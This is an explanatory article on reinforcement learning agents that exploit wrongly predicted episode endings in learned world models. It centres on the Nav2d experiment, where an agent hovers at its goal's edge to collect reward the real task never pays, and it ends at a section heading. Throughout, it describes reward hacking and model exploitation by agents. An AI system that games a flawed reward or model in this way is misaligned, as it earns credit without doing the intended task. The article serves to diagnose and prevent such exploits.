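# Exploiting a wrong episode ending in a learned model: how reinforcement learning agents earn reward that does not exist, and how to detect it

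## Episode endings and training inside a learned model

In some reinforcement learning tasks, reaching the goal gives the agent a single reward and ends the episode. If the agent trains inside a learned model that predicts the reward in some state but fails to predict the ending, the simulated episode continues and the agent receives the reward again at each step it stays there. The agent then learns to stay in that state, even though the real task would give the reward at most once.

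*Exploring the limits of hierarchical world models in reinforcement learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) reports an agent that exploited a wrong episode ending in its learned model. In a small navigation task called Nav2d, the agent headed straight for its goal and then jittered around the edge. Understanding how this can happen requires some reinforcement learning vocabulary and a rough picture of what a learned model contains.

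### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, describes the problem as a loop between the agent and its environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives the current state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number. For a robot in a maze, the state could be its position, the action a move, and the reward −1 for every step before it gets out. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

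The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and counts later ones for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards. Each return equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, and many learning algorithms use this relation.

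If reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the step that reaches it has a return of 1. If a learned model predicts the reward but not the ending, the agent can keep collecting that reward inside the model. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The model can therefore make the goal look up to 100 times as valuable as it is.

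A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts in that state and follows the policy.

### Endings and time limits

An episode is one run of a task from a start state to an ending, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. Some tasks have no natural ending. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes both kinds of task in the same way by treating an ending as a move into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward at every step, so its value is always zero. An episode with three rewards of 1 then produces 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and its return is the same whether one adds up the first three rewards or the whole infinite sequence. Since an ending is then a transition like any other, a learned model can also predict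 it wrongly.

The terminal condition is the rule that determines which states end an episode. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe *Gymnasium*, a software library of training environments in which this rule is a separate function, alongside those for transitions and rewards. They note that the classical mathematical description of such problems does not include this function, and that they need it for practical reasons.

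Many runs stop instead because they reach the experimenter's time limit. Towers and colleagues call this truncation, and illustrate how it differs from a true ending with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the episode truly ends after the last lap, the agent can cross the line on a course that would otherwise wreck the car a moment later, but if the run is only cut off there, the agent has to drive as though the race went on.

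The learning target for an episode's last step is the reward r alone at a true ending, but r + γv(s′) at a time limit, where v(s′) is the agent's own estimate of the value of the state reached when time runs out. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues call it a common mistake to use r alone at a time limit. When they corrected this, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps in Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, learned to hop for at least a million steps. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), the simulated runner HalfCheetah stops only at a time limit, by default 1,000 steps, while Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid also have a natural terminal condition.

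In some tasks the time limit is part of the problem, so the remaining time belongs in the state. Pardo and colleagues show this with a toy example. The agent can wait in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, but it cannot leave B and receives −1 for each further step there. The best policy is to jump at the last moment. An agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot learn this policy, and can do no better than stay in A.

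Learned models pick up episode endings from recorded data. If the records label time-outs as endings, the model has to fit endings that nothing in the state explains. Pardo and colleagues explain that endings seem random to an agent that cannot observe elapsed time, and that their apparent probability depends on the agent's behavior. An agent that stays in its start state for a whole episode of T steps would find an ending probability of 1/T there, while an agent that always leaves at once would find zero. A model trained on the same labels would presumably learn the same noise.

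### Learning a model and practising in it

Reinforcement learning needs many trials, which can be slow or expensive in the real environment. Model-based reinforcement learning replaces most of them with practice in a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state, and often the reward and whether the episode ends, from the current state and action. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the usual loop. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens, the designers fit the model to the stored data, the policy trains inside the model, and the agent returns to the real environment with the new policy to collect more data. Repeating the loop matters in a difficult environment because the agent can reach some places only after it has learned to get there, and the model has no data on them until then.

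Ha and Schmidhuber needed only a single pass for one of their own experiments. They recorded 10,000 runs of a random policy in a video game scenario where the player dodges fireballs, and trained a model to predict the next (compressed) image and whether the player would die. Because the model also predicted death, it could replace the game, and the agent could train entirely inside it. Without an ending predictor, the part of the model that gives the probability that the episode ends at a step, the player could never have lost the simulated game.

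Dreamer is a prominent recent system of this type. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran its third version on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Dreamer has a world model, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. The actor and critic both operate on the model's internal states. The actor learns from 16-step sequences that the model generates, with γ at 0.997, while the agent continues to collect real data. The critic's estimate covers all reward after the sixteenth step. Short sequences therefore give only limited protection, because a critic that has learned from sequences in which a reward keeps repeating can include those repeated rewards in its estimate far beyond the end of the sequence.

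Dreamer's world model has a design known as the recurrent state-space model. Schiewer and colleagues use a version of it, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), a system for flying agile drones, builds on the same design. The internal state has two parts: a recurrent memory of the steps so far, and a random sample that represents what is uncertain about the current step. Separate networks, called decoders, turn this state into predictions. One reconstructs the observation, another gives the reward, and a third gives the probability that the episode ends. (Dreamer predicts whether the episode continues, which amounts to the same thing.)

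The decoders all read the same state, but each has its own term in the training objective. No term in either system's objective compares the predicted reward with the predicted ending, so nothing forces the two to agree. In a task where reaching the goal both gives reward and ends the episode, the reward border, where reward begins, is the same line as the ending border, where endings begin, but the model learns the two borders separately. The learned borders will usually be close together if there is plenty of data near the goal. Where data are thin they can separate, and the model may then predict reward without an ending in the strip between them.

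How much such a strip is worth depends on how training uses the ending prediction. Schiewer and colleagues discount each predicted reward by γ for every step of delay and multiply it by the probability that the episode has not ended at any earlier step. They shift the ending probabilities by one step so that the reward on the final step, which the agent has earned, still counts. If the ending predictor gives 1 at the goal, the goal reward counts in full and all later rewards count as zero. If it gives 0.1, the reward predicted for the next step keeps 90% of its value before the discount by γ.

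### Rollouts with and without real observations

A rollout is a sequence of steps from the world model that starts with a short warm-up on real data. In a closed-loop rollout, the model then receives the real observation at every step, so it only has to predict one step ahead. In an open-loop or imagined rollout, the model continues from its own last state, with no observations to correct it. The agent has to train on imagined rollouts because it tries actions whose results nobody has observed in reality.

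According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), errors can grow in imagined rollouts because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. A local error can therefore alter every later prediction, particularly once the rollout has moved beyond the model's training data. Schiewer and colleagues put the reasonable maximum rollout length for their type of model at around 15 to 20 steps, depending on the environment's complexity.

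A missed ending also lets an imagined rollout continue past the goal, where no real data exist or could exist because real episodes stop there. Schiewer and colleagues make this point about a different component of their system, an agent that trains without access to the environment's endings, and they accept that the model may generalise to some extent. But it is not obvious what good generalisation would mean here. A reward decoder that has learned to output 1 for states inside the goal will quite likely keep doing so after the missed ending.

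### Model exploitation and reward hacking

Model exploitation means learning behaviour that scores well in a world model because the model is wrong, and that fails in reality. According to Schiewer and colleagues, the agent comes across an inaccuracy by accident and learns to use it for a return that doesn't exist. Further training usually corrects this. When the agent tries its new behaviour in the real environment, the resulting data contradict the model at exactly the place the agent exploited, and the next round of fitting repairs it. The repair depends on fresh data from that place. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets such data, and the Nav2d agent apparently did not get it either.

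*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses the example of an agent in a maze whose model lets it pass through walls. In one illustration, the agent reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while the valid route takes seven. The reward is correct, since the designer wants the agent to reach the goal quickly, but the model represents the walls incorrectly.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated reward that differs from what the designer wanted. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces as well as for winning. The program might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. This does not require a faulty model, because the program takes the pieces on a real board and collects the reward, whereas the maze agent's three-step route stops at the first real wall.

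*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares model exploitation with reward hacking. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. Reward hacking is the same reversal between two reward functions instead of two models of the environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that this difference affects what to ask people who give feedback. A person choosing the better of two maze runs may well pick the one through the wall because it is faster, and this feedback would strengthen the exploit. The same person may reject that run if asked which is more realistic.

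A missed ending has features of both model exploitation and reward hacking. Formally, it looks like a wrong transition, because the model sends the agent to another ordinary state instead of the absorbing one. Schiewer and colleagues therefore treat their case as model exploitation, which seems right. But the agent gains extra reward, and someone who saw only that it stayed at its goal and collected reward repeatedly might reasonably call this reward hacking and look for a flaw in the reward. A reward of 1 on arrival, after which the episode ends, may be exactly what the designer intended, but the model lets the agent collect it many times.

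The reward prediction alone can also be wrong. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports a case from a text adventure in which a world model generates the game's replies. When the agent tried to dance in a closet, the model replied that dancing was impossible there, followed by a made-up ten-point rise in the score, and the agent went on to try singing. With a missed ending, each predicted reward can be correct on its own, since being in the goal does give a reward of 1. The mistake is predicting a next step at which the agent can collect it. Comparing predicted rewards with recorded ones step by step might therefore not reveal the error.

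## Working out whether a task rewards the exploit

A wrong ending makes the agent behave worse only if the agent can gain from it. Whether it can gain depends on how the predicted ending enters the agent's training target and on the rewards the task gives around the ending. A designer can check both with a little algebra before training.

### How predicted endings enter the return

Number the steps of an imagined rollout 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let rₖ be the model's predicted reward at step k and dₖ its predicted probability that the episode ends there, so that 1 − dₖ is the probability of continuing. Schiewer and colleagues train their critic to estimate the average, over many rollouts, of

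V = r₀ + γ(1 − d₀)r₁ + γ²(1 − d₀)(1 − d₁)r₂ + …

The product in front of each reward stops one step before that reward, and this shift protects the final reward. If the formula also multiplied rₖ by 1 − dₖ, a correctly predicted ending would erase the goal reward. Staying at a spot just outside the goal, where the model predicts a reward of 1 but a value of only 0.1 for the ending, would still be worth about 8.3 with γ = 0.99. Staying at such spots would then be the only way to earn anything.

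Whether the product should include the current step depends on what reward the last step of an episode really gives. Li, Park and colleagues (2026) include it in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*. They trained a world model of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, and chose actions by scoring imagined sequences of 40 steps. Each step earns 1 for survival plus up to 1 for the predicted reward, and the score multiplies this by the probability that the bird has survived up to and including that step. A step on which the bird crashes should earn no survival bonus, so including the current step is right for this game. Their planner reached the 100-pipe limit in all ten test games.

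In practice, the training target usually comes from a recursive version of the formula:

Vₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − dₜ)[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁]

Here v(sₜ₊₁) is the critic's estimate for the next state, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout rather than that estimate. The factor 1 − dₜ multiplies only what comes after rₜ, so the target already includes the shift. Recent systems use the same structure. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which describes the fourth version of Dreamer, both write the factor as a continuation flag cₜ. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the discount as "usually gamma * (1 - done)".

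The recursive equation of Schiewer and colleagues has dₜ where it should have 1 − dₜ. In their June 2024 preprint, a footnote on the same page explains that dₜ = 1 marks an ending and that they therefore use 1 − dₜ for discounting. In the version published in *Scientific Reports* that November, this note is in the main text, but the equation is unchanged. As printed, the equation gives a target that excludes all future reward while the episode continues and includes it only once the episode has ended. This is almost certainly a misprint, since their agents learned to reach a distant reward in a maze, which they could hardly have done with such a target.

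The slip may come from an older equation with the same layout in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020). The factor in that equation is a predicted discount, which the model learns to set to 0.999 during an episode and to zero at its end, so it needs no "1 −" in front of it. Anyone rebuilding the Nav2d system from the paper should use 1 − dₜ.

### What lingering is worth

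Suppose that the agent has found a spot where the model predicts a reward r at every step and an ending with probability p. After one step, the agent has earned r and, with probability 1 − p, is in the same situation as before. The value V of lingering there therefore satisfies V = r + γ(1 − p)V, which gives

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the values are as follows.

| Predicted ending probability p | Value of lingering | Value over 15 steps only |
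|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 7.55 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 13.08 |
| 0 | 100 | 13.99 |

The real goal gives a reward of 1 only once, so the ending predictor can inflate the goal's value without missing the ending altogether. If it predicts an ending probability of 0.5 instead of 1, the goal looks almost twice as valuable as it is, and at 0.1 it looks nine times as valuable.

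The last column counts only the rewards inside a 15-step rollout. This reduces the false value when p is tiny, but at p = 0.1 most of it remains because it comes from the first dozen steps. The column also leaves out the critic, whose estimates tend towards the middle column because they have to satisfy V = r + γ(1 − p)V whatever the rollout length. A higher discount factor matters mainly when p is small. With Dreamer's γ of 0.997, lingering is worth 9.7 at p = 0.1 but 77 at p = 0.01.

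So far the model has paid the full reward at the lingering spot. Near the reward border, a learned reward prediction will more likely pass through intermediate values, so the agent has to choose between a smaller r at each step and a single real payment R inside the goal. Lingering wins when r / (1 − γ(1 − p)) is greater than R, or equivalently when

p < 1 − (1 − r/R)/γ

At γ = 0.99, if the model predicts half the real reward for each step of lingering, lingering has a higher predicted return than entering the goal whenever the predicted ending probability is below about 0.49. If the model predicts a tenth of the real reward, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and if it predicts a hundredth, lingering is never better. The same threshold applies to an agent that waits for one step and then enters the goal. Waiting earns r but lowers the expected value of the goal reward by R(1 − γ(1 − p)),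 because that reward comes later and the episode may end first. An agent can therefore increase its predicted return by waiting briefly at the border, without staying there for the whole rollout.

When γ is close to 1, the condition becomes roughly p < r/R, so lingering earns more than entering the goal when the model's reward, as a fraction of the real one, is larger than its ending probability. Uncertainty about the exact edge of the goal is not enough to create the exploit. If a model is unsure whether the agent has arrived, and so predicts half the reward and an ending probability of one half, lingering is worth 0.5/0.505, or 0.99, which is slightly less than entering the goal.

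Because values are so sensitive to p, it makes sense to check the predicted probabilities against real frequencies. Li and colleagues do this for a boxing game where episodes last about 1,400 decisions, so endings are very rare in the data. They weight each ending 1,000 times as heavily as an ordinary step when they train the predictor, then correct for the inflated probabilities. They also reject any predictor whose average ending probability is less than a quarter or more than four times the observed rate. Checking the average would catch a predictor that is wrong everywhere, but probably not one that is wrong only in a thin strip around a goal.

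### Sorting tasks by the sign of what comes next

An ending replaces the agent's whole future with zero. It is bad for the agent if that future would have been worth more than zero, and good if it would have been worth less. The effect of a wrong prediction at one step follows from this. If p_true is the real ending probability, p the predicted one, and V′ the value of the next state if the episode continues, then the model overstates the value of that step by

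γ(p_true − p)V′

For the agent that lingers at p = 0.1, this is 0.99 × 0.9 × 9.17, or about 8.17, which is the excess over the real reward of 1. The formula also gives a way to sort tasks.

| What the task pays | Error that benefits the agent in the model | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A reward on reaching the ending | A missed ending where the reward continues | Lingers at the border |
| A reward for each step survived | A missed ending | Avoids the predicted ending and seeks places where the model overlooks it |
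| A cost for each step | A false early ending | Heads for the false ending |
| Nothing that depends on when the episode ends | None | No exploit |

When the reward is at the ending, an agent can linger there as the Nav2d agent does, provided its way of moving allows it. Schiewer and colleagues consider a variant of Pointmaze, a maze in which a rolling ball has to reach a target, where touching the target would end the episode. They argue that the exploit would be difficult there because the ball has momentum and would have to approach the target quickly yet stop inside a narrow strip. In Nav2d, an action directly sets the agent's displacement, so the agent can stop or turn round anywhere.

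In survival tasks, such as the fireball game of Ha and Schmidhuber, the agent benefits from any danger that the model fails to predict. One example of a missed death comes from Flappy Bird, where Li and colleagues compared their model with two simpler ones that predict a single next state instead of a distribution. In one crash, all three models put the probability of death at 0.99 or higher when given the real image from just before the impact. When they had to generate the last six steps themselves, the main model still gave 0.97, while the simpler ones gave 0.07 and 0.05. A planner using either simpler model would still count at least 93% of the score predicted after the fatal crash. Both simpler models played badly, never clearing more than two pipes, but missed endings may not be the main reason, since this is only one crash and each simpler model had a single, untuned training run.

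In survival tasks, a false ending makes the agent avoid a place that is actually safe. This is not exploitation, because the agent collects no imaginary reward, but it may never collect the data that would show the model is wrong.

When each step carries a penalty, an agent can gain from a false ending but not from a missed one. The original version of Nav2d gives a penalty of 0.01 per step and no reward at the goal. Schiewer and colleagues conclude that no exploit arises in it, because entering the goal only stops the penalties. This is right for missed endings, which would only add penalties. But if the model predicted an ending slightly outside the goal, the agent could stop there and avoid the remaining penalties in the model, while in reality they would continue until the time limit. The incentive is weak, because the penalties in a 50-step episode total at most 0.5, and new data collected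 at the false ending would probably correct the model.

The unmodified Pointmaze belongs in the bottom row. Touching the target gives a reward of 1 but does not end the episode, which always runs for 200 steps. The real environment therefore allows an agent to stay at the target and keep collecting reward.

Many tasks mix these cases. The version of Nav2d with the exploit subtracts 0.01 per step and gives a reward of 1 at the goal. The subtraction hardly changes the result, because each step in the strip still earns 0.99. Whether a task rewards the exploit depends on the sign of V′, the value of everything still to come, at the place where the model might be wrong. V′ can be positive even where the next reward is negative.

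### When correct endings pull the agent the wrong way

The sign of the reward can distort behaviour even if the model predicts every ending correctly. The hierarchical system of Schiewer and colleagues has a second kind of agent, the goal-seeking agent, which receives goals from the level above. Its reward depends only on how close it is to the current goal, not on the environment's reward. In an early design, its episodes still ended wherever the real task ended.

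If the reward is the negative distance to the goal, the agent gets a negative reward for every step it spends away from the goal. It may then ignore the goal and go to a state that ends the real task, if such a state is easier to reach. Schiewer and colleagues describe regions around these states from which the agent always heads for the ending. When they used a positive reward that grows with proximity to the goal, the agent instead avoided endings, because an ending stopped the reward. If reaching the goal also ended the task, the agent often took a poor route or never arrived.

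Their solution was to hide the environment's endings from this agent and give it one of its own, with a probability that rises towards 1 as the agent gets close to its goal. With the negative distance as reward, the printed formula gives an ending probability above 0.99 everywhere, but it works as described if the distance is entered as a positive number. Schiewer and colleagues report in the preprint that without any ending, the agent jittered around its goal in navigation tasks, because moving about in the goal region was the best it could do once it had arrived. This made the recorded episodes longer and less rewarding. Jittering alone is therefore weak evidence of a wrong model, because an agent will also jitter when its task has no ending.

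Researchers had already found the same effect in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's behaviour. In a common method, a discriminator network learns to tell the agent's steps from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one popular formula for this reward can never be negative and another can never be positive, while the state after an ending counts as zero under both. The first formula therefore rewards the agent for putting off the ending, however well or badly it imitates the expert.

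Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second, and close to zero for going back from state 2 to state 1, which the expert never does. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before going to the goal earns about 1.06. The detour would stop earning more only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last one. The example has no world model, but the same reasoning applies at the goal border, where the agent can earn more by repeating a small reward than by going straight to a larger one that it can collect only once.

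*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. It adds that when a task has several endings and only some count as success, an agent with a reason to end the episode early may choose any ending.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the example into a pair of tests. Each has three states and a time limit of ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step from the second into the third, which ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should avoid ending the episode, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

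They ran three implementations of the same imitation algorithm, 15 times each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. Running only one of the tests would have hidden the fault in at least one implementation. An algorithm that learns rewards by comparing pairs of short clips varied between expert and random performance from run to run. Every state gives the same reward and the clips were of equal length, so their total rewards were equal. The comparisons therefore provided no information, and the algorithm kept its random initial rewards.

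These tests have correct endings and faulty learned rewards, so they provide little evidence about how often world models mispredict endings. But a designer could still test in pairs, by training the same agent in its world model on two versions of a task with opposite reward signs and checking whether it wrongly prolongs episodes in one and wrongly cuts them short in the other.

### Why training finds such spots

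A strip of wrong predictions around a goal may be so thin that a random agent would almost never enter it. A trained agent is more likely to enter it, because training favours actions with high predicted value, and the wrong predictions that matter here are the ones that raise that value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the optimiser itself creates this danger, even without an adversary.

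A goal might have 1,000 places around its edge, each really worth 1. The model values 990 of them correctly, but at the other ten it predicts the full reward and only a 0.1 probability that the episode ends, so they appear to be worth 9.17. The model's average estimate is 1.08, which looks accurate, but an agent that picks the best place will choose one of the ten and expect about nine times what it will get. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it for policies fitted to data in general, and warns that it can occur even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

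Schiewer and colleagues train the actor by sending gradients through the world model, so each update changes its actions in the direction that raises predicted value, and the agent does not have to compare places one by one. Lowering the ending probability p raises that value, and the effect is steeper when p is already low. At p = 0.5, a small reduction in p adds about 3.9 times its size to the value of lingering, and at p = 0.1 about 83 times. The agent therefore has a stronger reason to find the spot where p is lowest once it has moved a little way into the strip. The weight that training gives to each imagined step can add to this effect. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues weight steps by the cumulative predicted discount, so steps after a likely ending hardly count. If the model misses the ending, the impossible steps after it count almost as much as real ones.

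Even without gradients, an agent that tries actions at random and repeats what scored well will drift towards such spots. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned video model, warns that a policy trained as if imagined rollouts were accurate will learn to pursue successes that occur only in the model.

It is less clear that gradients make things worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted and actual returns of plans in a navigation task. All the planners overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. A planner that used only gradients overestimated the most at 20 and 30 steps, but the paper found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. It attributes the planners' shared optimism to a value estimate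 that is optimistic by design. A gap between predicted and actual return is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the agent has found an exploit.

### A checklist for a new task

1. For each kind of ending, ask what the agent would earn if the episode carried on from there. If the answer is positive, look for missed endings, and if it is negative, look for false ones. Treat success and failure separately, since they can have opposite signs.
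2. Check whether the real environment would also pay the agent for staying. If it would, repeated reward is not an exploit.
3. Put the task's discount factor and goal reward into p < 1 − (1 − r/R)/γ, and see how far the predicted reward can run ahead of the predicted ending before lingering pays.
4. Ask whether the agent can stop or turn round within a narrow strip. Momentum makes this harder, and fine control of position makes it easier.
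5. Read the code that computes the training target, and not only the published equation. It should multiply later rewards by 1 − d, and it should leave the final reward intact if the real task pays it.

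## The Nav2d experiment: an agent that hovers at the edge of its goal

Schiewer and colleagues encountered wrong episode endings while studying an agent they had built to plan on two time scales. In four test tasks, it did at best as well as a simpler agent that plans on only one time scale. To find out why, they changed the reward in the simplest task. In the changed version, the agent travelled efficiently to its goal but often failed to enter it.

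### The task

In Nav2d, a small disc moves around an empty rectangle. The disc and a larger circular goal start each episode at random positions, and the agent observes both positions. Each action moves the disc in any direction by up to about three times its diameter, and the disc has no momentum. In the standard version, each step gives a reward of -0.01, and the episode ends when the disc enters the goal or after 50 steps. The modified version keeps this penalty and adds a reward of 1 for entering the goal.

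Hovering outside the goal loses little reward at each step, but the total loss can be large. The rewards add up to 0.90 if the disc enters the goal on its tenth step, but to −0.50 if it stays outside until the time limit.

### A model that moves eight steps at a time

Errors in an imagined rollout tend to grow with every step, which is one reason to build a model that takes fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a step-by-step model, which needs up to 16 predictions to look two seconds ahead, with a coarser model that needs one. The step-by-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the coarser model was more accurate beyond about a second and a half.

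Schiewer and colleagues use a world model on each of two levels, both with Dreamer's recurrent design. The lower-level model predicts every real step. In Nav2d, the upper-level model advances eight real steps at a time, so a full 50-step episode takes seven upper-level steps, the last one incomplete. To train the upper-level model, they cut each recorded episode into eight-step chunks and compress each chunk into a single step.

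| Eight real steps | One upper-level step |
|---|---|
| Eight rewards | Their average |
| Eight ending flags (1 if the episode ends at that step, otherwise 0) | The largest, so 1 if the episode ends anywhere in the chunk |
| Eight actions | One abstract action, a shorter list of numbers |
| Eight internal states of the lower-level model | The last one, which serves as a goal |

The abstract action comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original. Here the input is eight two-dimensional displacements, or 16 numbers. Of the four sizes of abstract action tested, the agent did best with 4 or 8 numbers in standard Nav2d.

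By design, this compression uses only what happened in recorded episodes and doesn't depend on how well the lower level currently follows instructions. If the upper level's rewards depended on the lower level's skill, the same abstract decision would earn more as the lower level improved, and the upper level would have to keep relearning what its decisions were worth.

To act in the real environment, the upper-level agent picks an abstract action, and the upper-level model predicts the state that will follow. A decoder turns this prediction into a goal, which is an internal state of the lower-level model. The goal-seeking agent on the lower level then has eight real steps to reach that state. It receives the goal but not the abstract action, so no part of the system executes the abstract action.

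The upper-level agent trains on imagined rollouts from the upper-level model alone. If data from modified Nav2d is compressed correctly, the longer time step gives the agent no way to earn a positive reward more than once. A chunk that doesn't reach the goal has an average reward of −0.01. A chunk that does reach it has a positive average, even if the disc arrives on the eighth step, but its ending flag is always 1, so the episode ends there.

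### How averaging changes the goal reward

Although averaging preserves the sign of the reward, it can change the size a great deal. Suppose that the disc enters the goal on step m of a chunk and that the average covers only the m steps that took place. The upper-level reward is then

r = (1 − 0.01m)/m = 1/m − 0.01

This is 0.99 for an entry on the first step of the chunk, 0.49 on the second and only 0.115 on the eighth. Schiewer and colleagues pad incomplete chunks and mask out the padding, which suggests that they do average in this way. (Their printed formula adds nine rewards and divides by eight, but the example they illustrate averages the correct number of steps.)

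If so, the upper-level agent earns more by waiting at the edge, even in a perfect model. It earns 0.115 if it enters on the eighth step of a chunk. If it waits just outside and enters on the first step of the next chunk, it earns −0.01 and then 0.99, which is worth 0.97 at γ = 0.99. In the real task, waiting would only reduce its reward by 0.01. This is an inference from the published description, and the code may treat the last chunk differently. If the code always divides the reward by eight, every entry is worth about 0.12 and the timing hardly matters.

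A smaller goal reward also makes the exploit easier. A stray reward prediction of 0.06 at the border is negligible beside a goal reward of 1, but it is half of a goal reward of 0.12. With the smaller reward, the agent gains by lingering whenever the predicted ending probability is below about 0.49. Waiting also carries little penalty on the upper level, because eight steps outside the goal have a total reward of −0.08 but appear there as a single reward of −0.01.

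The timing effect could explain a short pause before the disc enters the goal, but not rollouts that collect several positive rewards, which are the main evidence for a wrong episode ending.

### From odd behaviour to a hypothesis

The hierarchical agent struggled notably more in modified Nav2d than it had without the goal reward. Schiewer and colleagues report this in words, without a learning curve, so the size of the drop is unknown. They reviewed the recorded episodes by hand and found a pattern in which the agent took a direct, efficient route to the goal, then either jittered close to the edge for a few steps or moved away again. It had evidently learned where the goal was.

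Several parts of the system could make the agent hover, so real episodes alone can't identify the cause. In an early design, the goal-seeking agent jittered around its own goals. The actor also receives a training bonus for reaching states where the world model has recently changed, and such changes are likely at the edge of a goal.

Schiewer and colleagues found the same jittering in the imagined rollouts used to train the upper-level agent, where the goal-seeking agent takes no part. They also found that some of these rollouts had positive rewards at several steps where the ending flag was not 1, which cannot happen in the real task.

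Schiewer and colleagues hypothesize that the model's reward border and ending border don't coincide everywhere, and that the agent learns to go where the model already gives reward but doesn't yet end the episode. Their preprint illustrates this with a drawing, which the journal version moves to the supplement. Two paths from compressed real data lead into the goal, while an imagined path of the upper-level agent jitters at the goal's edge. A close-up shows gaps between the two borders in places, but these borders are illustrative and were not measured.

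An earlier accuracy check had shown no sign of trouble. Schiewer and colleagues compared both models' predictions with recorded episodes over stretches of 32 real steps, or four upper-level steps. The errors were mild for rewards and ending flags and larger for predicted goals. They used only recorded actions, to keep the agent's choices out of the comparison, so the check couldn't reveal a fault that appears only when the agent chooses. It also seems to have used standard Nav2d, where the reward is −0.01 at every step, so a model can predict it well without learning anything about a reward for reaching the goal.

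### Counting rollouts with more than one positive reward

To test the hypothesis, Schiewer and colleagues measured the share of imagined training rollouts that contained more than one step of positive reward. They interpret such rollouts as exploitative. They measured this share for the upper-level agent and for a single-level agent, which trains in an ordinary step-by-step model of the same task.

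The upper-level agent produced substantially more of them. The single-level agent produced some too, but its share fell during training and settled at a low value after about 15,000 to 20,000 real steps. The results appear only as curves, without exact percentages.

They give two reasons for the single-level agent's improvement. By that time, real data had corrected most of the faults in its model. The agent had also recently finished a phase of training in which it sometimes took random actions, so it was trying fewer unusual actions and finding fewer new faults. The curve doesn't show how much each effect contributed. To separate them, one could freeze the agent at the end of the random phase and keep updating the model, or freeze the model and keep updating the agent.

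The count is a sensible first test because it needs no comparison with a real rollout. Two positive rewards in one episode are wrong whatever the agent did. But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more exploitation.

- Small errors can change the sign of a reward. A step outside the goal has a true reward of −0.01, so a prediction that is too high by slightly more than 0.01 counts as positive. If the upper-level model is noisier, it will produce more of these by chance.
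- The count does not require a missed ending. An imagined rollout can continue after a predicted ending, and the training target then gives almost no weight to later rewards. A rollout with a correct ending followed by more predicted rewards would still be in the count, although the agent gains nothing from it.
- Upper-level rollouts cover more time. Fifteen upper-level steps correspond to 120 real steps, more than two full episodes, while 15 lower-level steps may finish before the disc reaches the goal. If both agents train on rollouts with the same number of steps, the upper-level agent has many more chances to earn a second reward.

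Schiewer and colleagues also don't state how many training runs the two curves represent. The difference is still in the direction their hypothesis predicts, and it agrees with what they saw in individual rollouts. But the count can't establish whether the agent's choices cause the impossible rewards, because a model that was inaccurate near the edge of the goal might produce them whatever the agent did.

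### Starting from a ring around the goal

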